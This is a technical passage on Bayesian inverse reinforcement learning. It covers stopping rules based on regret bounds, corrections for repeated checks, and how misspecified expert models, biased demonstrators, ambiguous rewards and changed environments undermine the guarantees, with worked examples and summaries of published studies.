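Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach the robot the gridworld and driving tasks through an online interface. Each person completed six rounds, one for each combination of task and stopping rule, without knowing which rule was in use. They demonstrated one action at a time until the robot said it had enough demonstrations, and then rated the learned policy from 1 to 5. The regret rule used a threshold of 30%.

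| | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Held-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld, rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving, share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving, rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant in both tasks. The differences in ratings were not, which is unsurprising with 11 people.

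The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than it had in simulation with the same threshold, even though 14% of the people's actions in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative states, whereas the simulation chose states at random. That seems likely, and it would also explain why the share of states the simulated robot needed fell by only about 13% when it asked about the state with the highest regret quantile. That saving is relative to random states, and a teacher who chooses informative states may already provide most of it.

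### Checking after every demonstration

A learner that checks its bound after every demonstration has many chances to stop by mistake. But by the calibration argument, an exact reward posterior remains valid however often the learner checks it, as long as the true reward comes from the prior. That argument averages over the prior, and de Heide and Grünwald point out that some default priors don't integrate to 1, so calibration in this sense isn't defined for them. This problem affects a flat prior over all real-valued rewards but not Brown and Niekum's uniform prior over normalised weights.

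Sampling error accumulates over repeated checks because each check uses new posterior samples. Suppose the policy's true posterior probability of failure stays just above 5% through 20 checks. Each check, using 495 independent samples, wrongly passes the policy with probability 0.038, so the chance of at least one wrong pass is 54%.

The damage is usually small, however, because the learner is likely to make this mistake only when the policy is close to passing anyway. If the true failure probability is 8%, the policy passes a single check about once in 100,000 times, and 20 checks raise this only to about once in 5,000. Accumulated error turns a 5% guarantee into perhaps 6% or 7%, so making the guarantee hold as stated requires a correction.

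The simplest correction is to divide $\kappa$ by the planned number of checks. With 20 checks and $\kappa = 0.05$, each check may have an error probability of at most 0.0025. The smallest usable number of samples then rises from 59 to 117. With 495 samples, the bound becomes the 484th smallest value, so the learner may stop only if at most 11 samples exceed the tolerance, down from 16. The probability of an error in any of the checks is at most 0.05, whether or not the checks are independent. Averaged over the prior, the probability that the learner certifies a policy with too much regret is then at most $\delta + \kappa = 0.10$.

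If the number of checks isn't known in advance, the $n$th check can use $\kappa/(n(n+1))$. These shares add up to at most $\kappa$, however many checks there are. At the 20th check, the learner needs at least 177 samples to stop, and with 495 samples it may stop only if at most eight exceed the tolerance.

The learner can also check repeatedly while the demonstrations stay the same, adding posterior samples until the answer is clear. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, derive bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the learner can stop sampling at any point. These bounds are looser than those from a single planned check. For the 95% quantile with $\kappa = 0.05$, their closed formula gives no bound until there are about 570 independent samples. With 5,000, the bound is roughly the 96.5th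 percentile of the sample, whereas a single planned check would use the 95.5th.

### From the first demonstration to the last

The steps below use $\delta = \kappa = 0.05$, at most 20 checks, and 495 samples that are close to independent.

1. Before collecting anything, fix the prior, the rationality coefficient, the units of regret, the tolerance and the number of checks. A wrong rationality coefficient can make the bound too low, which no amount of sampling will reveal.
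2. After each demonstration, or each batch of them, sample the posterior again from all the data with at least four chains. Discard the result if $\hat R$ is 1.01 or more, or if the effective sample size in the tail is too small.
3. Choose the apprentice policy, then draw fresh samples and compute its regret under each. If the policy comes from the most probable reward in the same chain, that sample has a regret of zero by construction.
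4. Count the samples with a regret above the tolerance. If there are 11 or fewer, stop. If there are 34 or more, the true quantile is probably too high, and the learner needs another demonstration.
5. If the count is between 12 and 33, draw a larger set of posterior samples before troubling the expert again. This counts as one of the 20 checks.
6. If the checks run out, report the latest bound and leave the policy uncertified. Starting a new series of 20 would need a new allowance for error.

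Checking after every fifth demonstration instead of every one reduces the number of checks, so the count at each can be less strict. The learner may then collect up to four more demonstrations than it needed, which matters little if each is a single action but a lot if each is an hour of driving.

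## When the assumptions fail: the wrong expert model, ambiguous rewards and changed environments

The stopping procedure assumes that the expert follows the Boltzmann formula with a known rationality coefficient, and that both expert and learner know how the environment works. It also assumes that the learner will act in the same environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If any of these assumptions is false, the learner can pass every check and still certify a bad policy, as it can with a confident prior on the wrong reward.

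### An overestimated rationality coefficient

In the earlier problem with one state and two actions, one action is better by 1, the expert has $\beta = 1$, and the learner stops once the log-odds reach 2.94. Each answer moves the log-odds by the $\beta$ the learner assumes, so a learner that assumes $\beta = 3$ stops after one answer.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Lead needed | Average number of queries | Failure probability under the posterior | True failure rate |
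|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12.9 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 5.9 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.7% | 26.9% |

Assuming half the true value roughly doubles the number of queries, but assuming three times the true value makes the guarantee false, so it is safer to guess low. Melo and Lopes's theorem likewise requires the learner to overestimate the expert's noise.

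Brown and Niekum tested this on their 9×9 grids with a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With $\beta = 50$, their bounds often fell below the true regret. With $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were nearly always valid and still tighter than the worst-case bound from feature counts.

To see why $\beta = 50$ is too high, suppose the demonstrator's random action is 0.5 worse than the best one under the true reward. At $\beta = 50$, this one mistake makes the true reward $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times less likely than if the demonstrator had chosen the best action. At $\beta = 5$, the factor is only about 12. A 100-step trajectory contains about 15 such mistakes, so at $\beta = 50$ the posterior moves to rewards under which they would be deliberate choices.

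No value of $\beta$ is right for this demonstrator. With four actions, one of them best, the demonstrator picks the best action 17 times as often as any given alternative, however large the gap in value between them. Matching that ratio requires $\beta = 28$ where the gap is 0.1 and $\beta = 2.8$ where it is 1.

### Inferring beta and testing the fit

The learner can treat $\beta$ as another unknown. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ in the two-action problem. After one answer, the posterior failure probability is 0.158, so it asks again. If the second answer agrees with the first, the probability drops to 0.049 and the learner stops. If the answers conflict, $\beta = 1$ becomes more likely, and the learner needs one action to lead by three answers before it stops. When $\beta$ really is 1, this learner fails in 9% of runs, compared with 27% for the learner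 that assumed $\beta = 3$. Its failure rate is still above 5% because the guarantee now applies to the average over both values of $\beta$, which is 4.7%.

Demonstrations alone can't separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward. One remedy is to ask the expert to choose between options whose rewards differ by a known amount. If the expert picks an option worth 1 more than the alternative in 73 of 100 trials, the estimate of $\beta$ is $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.44. A cautious learner would use the lower end. Brown and Niekum leave the tuning of $\beta$ to future work, but point to Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), who learned a similar parameter from many demonstrations of varying quality.

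Repeating questions also tests the assumed $\beta$. An expert with $\beta = 3$ contradicts an earlier answer to the same question 9% of the time, compared with 39% for $\beta = 1$. If ten pairs of answers include four contradictions, $\beta = 3$ is hard to believe, because it would produce four or more less than 1% of the time. The learner has to schedule these pairs in advance. Otherwise, if it wrongly assumes $\beta = 3$, it would stop after one answer and never see a contradiction.

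More flexible reward models make it harder to test whether the expert is Boltzmann-rational. If every action in every state can have its own reward, any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, so a good fit is no evidence for the model. Testing it requires either restricting the reward, for example to one penalty per terrain type, or predicting the expert's choices in a second environment.

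### Which errors stay small

Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes in the expert model are harmless when the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the reward is unrestricted. A wrong $\beta$ is the only error in the Boltzmann model that still lets the learner infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the reward only has to give the right optimal policy, it is enough that the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes a perfect expert is not robust to any misspecification.

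A learner that assumes the wrong $\beta$ can get the ranking right and the regret bound wrong. The earlier expert goes down nine times as often as right, so $\beta$ times the gap is 2.2. If the true $\beta$ is 1, the gap is 2.2, but a learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ infers a gap of 0.22. With a tolerance of 1, it would accept a policy that goes right, although that policy's regret is 2.2. Normalised regret avoids this problem because the error in scale cancels.

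A learner would get even normalised regret wrong with Brown and Niekum's demonstrator. This demonstrator meets the weaker condition if it splits ties evenly, so a learner with unlimited data would find the best actions. But a learner with $\beta = 5$ would infer a gap of 0.57 in every state, whether the true gap was 0.01 or 5.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true reward when the human model is slightly wrong. They analyze the maximum-likelihood reward, which a posterior with a smooth prior also approaches as data accumulate.

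Hong and colleagues first show that with continuous actions, for any data set and any assumed model, there is a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. In their example, a human with one particular kind of reward is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the demonstrated one. The interval can be so narrow that the human's policy hardly differs from the model's overall. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the human's deviations from the model have to coincide exactly with the actions in the data.

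Their second result is a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. If the data determine $\theta^*$ uniquely, and the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in the parameters at a rate of at least $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})\right].$$

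In the two-action problem, a learner that assumes $\beta = 3$ eventually estimates the gap as 1/3 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.44. The divergence between the human and the model is 0.27 nats. If the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, $c$ is 0.197 and the bound is 2.8, about six times the actual squared error.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the human discounts by $\gamma^*$ and the model by $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

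$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}.$$

With five actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.85 and 0.9, this allows a divergence of 33 nats, over 100 times that in the previous example. The result is useful because the error shrinks in proportion to the bias. In the paper's experiments, the reward error fell steadily as the model came closer to the human's behavior, both for simulated biases and for a policy fitted to ten people playing a lunar-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

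Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion about errors in the discount factor or the transition dynamics. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the rewards' units. They prove that either error, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

The shaping terms $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them, so large potentials can leave large differences when the discount factor changes. Suppose $\Phi = 1{,}000$ on one square and the terms use $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent then discounts by 0.91, each visit to that square leaves a difference of $(0.9-0.91)\times 1{,}000 = -10$, as large in magnitude as the goal's reward in the 3×3 gridworld. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data determine the reward. A prior that makes huge rewards implausible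 also helps, since a potential of 10 leaves a difference of only 0.1.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous expert model is safe against all small changes in behaviour. If one action is better by 0.01 and $\beta = 1$, the expert picks it 50.25% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. The reversal matters less for a learner with an absolute tolerance, because the wrong choice loses only 0.01.

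### Systematic human bias

More demonstrations average out the expert's random mistakes, but if the mistakes are systematically biased, they make the learner more confident in a wrong reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that its reward estimate converges quickly even when the expert model is wrong. However, it converges to the reward that best imitates the expert, which may not be the expert's own.

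Suppose a reward of 1 lies two moves away and a reward of 4 lies six moves away, with $\gamma = 0.9$. At the start, the near reward is worth 0.81 and the far one 2.13. A person who plans only four moves ahead never considers the far reward and walks to the near one. If the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 10$, then under the true reward this choice is about 500,000 times less likely than walking to the far one. The learner therefore infers that the near reward is larger, or the far one smaller, than it is.

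Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several such biases, including short planning horizons, optimism and an exaggerated belief in their own control over chance events. They computed the exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards in small random environments. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior.

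Biased behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models it correctly. In a simulated motorway merge with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their demonstrations gave only 0.004 of the 1.386 nats needed to identify the reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead gave 0.696 nats, because those who cared enough about speed overtook off the road.

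Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of the bias is often good enough. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength led to much better inference than using the Boltzmann model. When a simulated person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, it even helped to model them as someone who discounts the future too steeply.

A practical fix is to include a few biased experts among the candidates and infer the type of expert along with the reward, but the data can't always separate the two. Skalse and Abate cite a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which shows that learning the reward and the expert model together from one stream of behaviour always allows degenerate solutions. For example, an expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. The learner has to rule out such experts by assumption.

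Varying the task can reveal a more ordinary bias. If the person who walked to the near reward prefers the other one when both are two moves away, they probably have a short planning horizon, because a real preference for the near reward would not depend on distance.

### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

Even with a correct expert model, part of the reward posterior may never narrow. The simplest case is an unreachable state. Suppose the 3×3 gridworld has an extra square behind a locked door next to the starting corner. The expert can't enter it, so the posterior for the square's reward stays equal to the prior, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The apprentice can't enter it either, so this uncertainty adds nothing to its regret.

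Now someone unlocks the door, and entering the new square ends the episode. The detour to the goal is worth 6.56 and the new square is worth 0.9 times its reward, so the detour has a regret above 0.1 whenever that reward exceeds 7.4. The posterior probability that it does is 23%, and more demonstrations with the door locked would not change that.

Potential shaping has the same effect in states that the expert does visit. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, leaves the one it chose, and the episode ends. Leaving room B gives a reward of 8. The learner considers it equally likely that leaving room A gives a reward of 10 or that entering it gives a reward of 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing A is worth 9 in both cases and choosing B is worth 7.2, so the expert behaves identically. The posterior stays at even odds however many demonstrations the learner sees, but choosing A has no regret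 under either reward.

Since shaping never changes regret in the original environment, the learner doesn't need the exact reward there. For a soft-optimal expert, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that $\ln \pi(a|s)$, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, can serve as the reward. In units where $\beta = 1$, this gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

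Suppose that the building changes and room A's exit locks, so the episode ends as soon as the agent enters.

| Choice | Regret if leaving A pays | Regret if entering A pays |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 7.2 | 0 |
| Room B | 0 | 1.8 |

With a tolerance of 1, both choices now fail the PAC condition with posterior probability 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are unavoidable in general. If the transitions differ in even one state, two rewards can explain the expert's behaviour equally well in the old environment but be as far apart as their scale allows in the new one.

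The learner can detect this problem by computing regret in the environment where the apprentice will act. The old certificate gives no guarantee there, but the posterior samples still reflect the remaining uncertainty about the reward. If the regret quantile in the new environment stays level as demonstrations from the old one accumulate, the old environment probably can't provide the missing information. The value at which the quantile levels off depends on the prior, however much data the learner collects from the old environment.

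Outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. If the learner knows that entering a room never earns a reward, the ambiguity about room A disappears. Econometricians often fix the reward of one action per state, such as doing nothing, to remove this kind of ambiguity. A policy that is robust across the compatible rewards limits the harm the ambiguity can cause but doesn't resolve it.

Demonstrations from a different environment can resolve this ambiguity. In the building with the locked exit, an expert with $\beta = 1$ chooses room B with probability 0.999 if the reward is for leaving A and 0.14 if it is for entering A. After two choices of room B, the probability that the reward is for leaving rises from 0.5 to 0.98, which no number of demonstrations in the original building could achieve.

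### Choosing the environment for the next demonstration

If the learner can change the environment, it can choose settings in which the expert's actions will be informative. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, proposes requesting demonstrations in environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. In experiments, this produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did, but the method has no theoretical guarantee.

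*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can choose from a fixed set of possible dynamics. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks one and observes $m$ whole trajectories from a soft-optimal expert with a known $\beta$. The reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The method has two phases. During the warm-up, the learner cycles through all the dynamics until its reward estimate is reliable. In the active phase, it picks the dynamics with the largest information gain,

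$$g_k(P) = \left\|\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\right\|.$$

The matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ measures how strongly the expert's behaviour under dynamics $P$ depends on each direction in the space of rewards, and $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the sum of these matrices over the first $k$ rounds. The inverse covers only directions that some available dynamics can reveal. The gain is large when $P$ would reveal directions that earlier rounds gave little information about.

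Suppose the rewards for entering and leaving room A in the two-room building are unknown. When the exit is open, the expert's choice depends on the entry reward plus 0.9 times the exit reward, and when it is locked, the choice depends only on the entry reward. Each layout's gain is then one divided by the number of rounds spent in it, so after ten rounds with the exit open and one with it locked, the gains are 0.1 and 1, respectively.

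Suppose the exit is locked in only one of 100 buildings. Cycling through them for 100 rounds gives one round with the exit locked, which leaves a gain of 1 for that layout. The active rule splits its rounds evenly between the locked and unlocked layouts, so both gains fall to 0.02. Its performance depends on how many separate things there are to learn about the reward, rather than on the number of buildings.

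Villin and colleagues prove that the error under every available set of dynamics is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}$$

up to logarithms, with high probability over the demonstrations. This requires the warm-up to take at most half the rounds and $m$ to stay below a limit. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward directions that the available dynamics can reveal between them, and $d_\star$ is the effective dimension, which is at least $d_U/\beta$. If both are 10, an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 trajectories, before constants and logarithms.

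This error includes an entropy bonus and compares the apprentice with the noisy expert, so it is not regret against the best policy. The guarantee still holds if the assumed $\beta$ is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

For dynamics outside the set, the bound has a second term that does not shrink as $n$ or $m$ grows. This term measures how much the new dynamics depend on reward directions that cannot be learned from any of the available dynamics. For example, if the exit is open in every available building, no number of demonstrations will show what to do when it is locked. Only a wider choice of environments can reduce this term.

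In one experiment, the learner chose among ten random environments with 20 states each. After 100 trajectories, Villin and colleagues measured the worst error over 1,000 environments the learner had not seen. The table shows this error multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
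| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the improvement in the evenly diverse set comes from using more than one environment. Actively choosing environments matters more when some are nearly redundant and others are unusual.

The advantage was larger in a set of 100 mazes with 49 squares each. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 trajectories to reach the error that cycling reached with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. The proof covers only the two-phase version, so the version without a warm-up, which performed best in practice, has no guarantee. The learner often picked mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally rewarding.

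If rearranging the environment is impossible, any guarantee has to rely on the existing data. Villin and colleagues cite Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who bound the error of transferring a reward from one source environment to a known target. The bound holds only if the source data cover the situations that arise in the target.

### An expert with false beliefs

An expert can also be wrong about the environment. Suppose that room A's exit is open but the expert believes it is locked. Leaving room B still gives a reward of 8, and the learner initially considers rewards of 12 and 2 for leaving room A equally likely. The expert chooses room B. With $\beta = 1$, a learner that assumes the expert knows which exits are open assigns 97% probability to the lower reward and certifies room B after this one choice. If the reward for leaving room A is really 12, the regret is 3.6.

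If the learner instead allows a 10% chance that the expert thinks the exit is locked, the same answer gives the low payment a probability of only 0.89. Further choices of room B never raise it above 0.91, because an expert who thinks the exit is locked would also keep choosing room B. The learner can't reach 95% by repeating the question, but it can tell the expert that the exit is open and ask again.

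Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics together. Their prior on those beliefs is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\lambda \sum \ln \hat P(s'|s,a)\right),$$

where $\hat P$ is the expert's supposed model of the environment and the sum runs over observed transitions. A large $\lambda$ means that the expert probably understands the environment well. With $\lambda$ near zero, the learner can explain almost any action by a convenient false belief.

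The experiment used a 5×5 grid and 100 trajectories of 50 steps. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the learner assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal and inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With $\lambda = 0.5$ or 10, the high rewards stayed close to the goal and the learner inferred fewer impossible moves. Fitting the dynamics first and the reward afterwards also spread the reward too widely.

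Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat the earlier methods in six of nine settings on standard simulated robots, given ten expert trajectories and a separate set of recorded transitions. The researchers attribute this to a side effect of a large $\lambda$, which makes the inferred dynamics accurate where there are data and pessimistic elsewhere, so the policy avoids unfamiliar situations.

Their theorem shows how sensitive performance is to errors in the dynamics. Part of the bound on the gap between expert and apprentice is

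$$\frac{\gamma(C+1)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_P},$$

where $\epsilon_P$ is the average divergence between the true and the estimated transitions, and $C$ limits how much more often the apprentice visits any state-action pair than the expert does. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward plus $\ln|A|$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $C = 2$, five actions and rewards up to 1, an error of only 0.0001 nats contributes about 10, which is as much as the best possible return.

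Wei and colleagues compute a single most probable estimate, so their method doesn't give a regret quantile. But they note that sampling the full posterior is feasible. They leave suitable priors for biased human experts to future work.

The data give some warning of both kinds of error about the dynamics. If the learner's own model is wrong, the observed transitions will not match it, and the learner can refit the model or put a prior on it. If the expert's beliefs are wrong, the expert may act differently after a surprise. A person who discovers that room A's exit is open will start to use it, so early and late answers to the same question will differ. The learner should then give the early answers less weight or ask for new ones.
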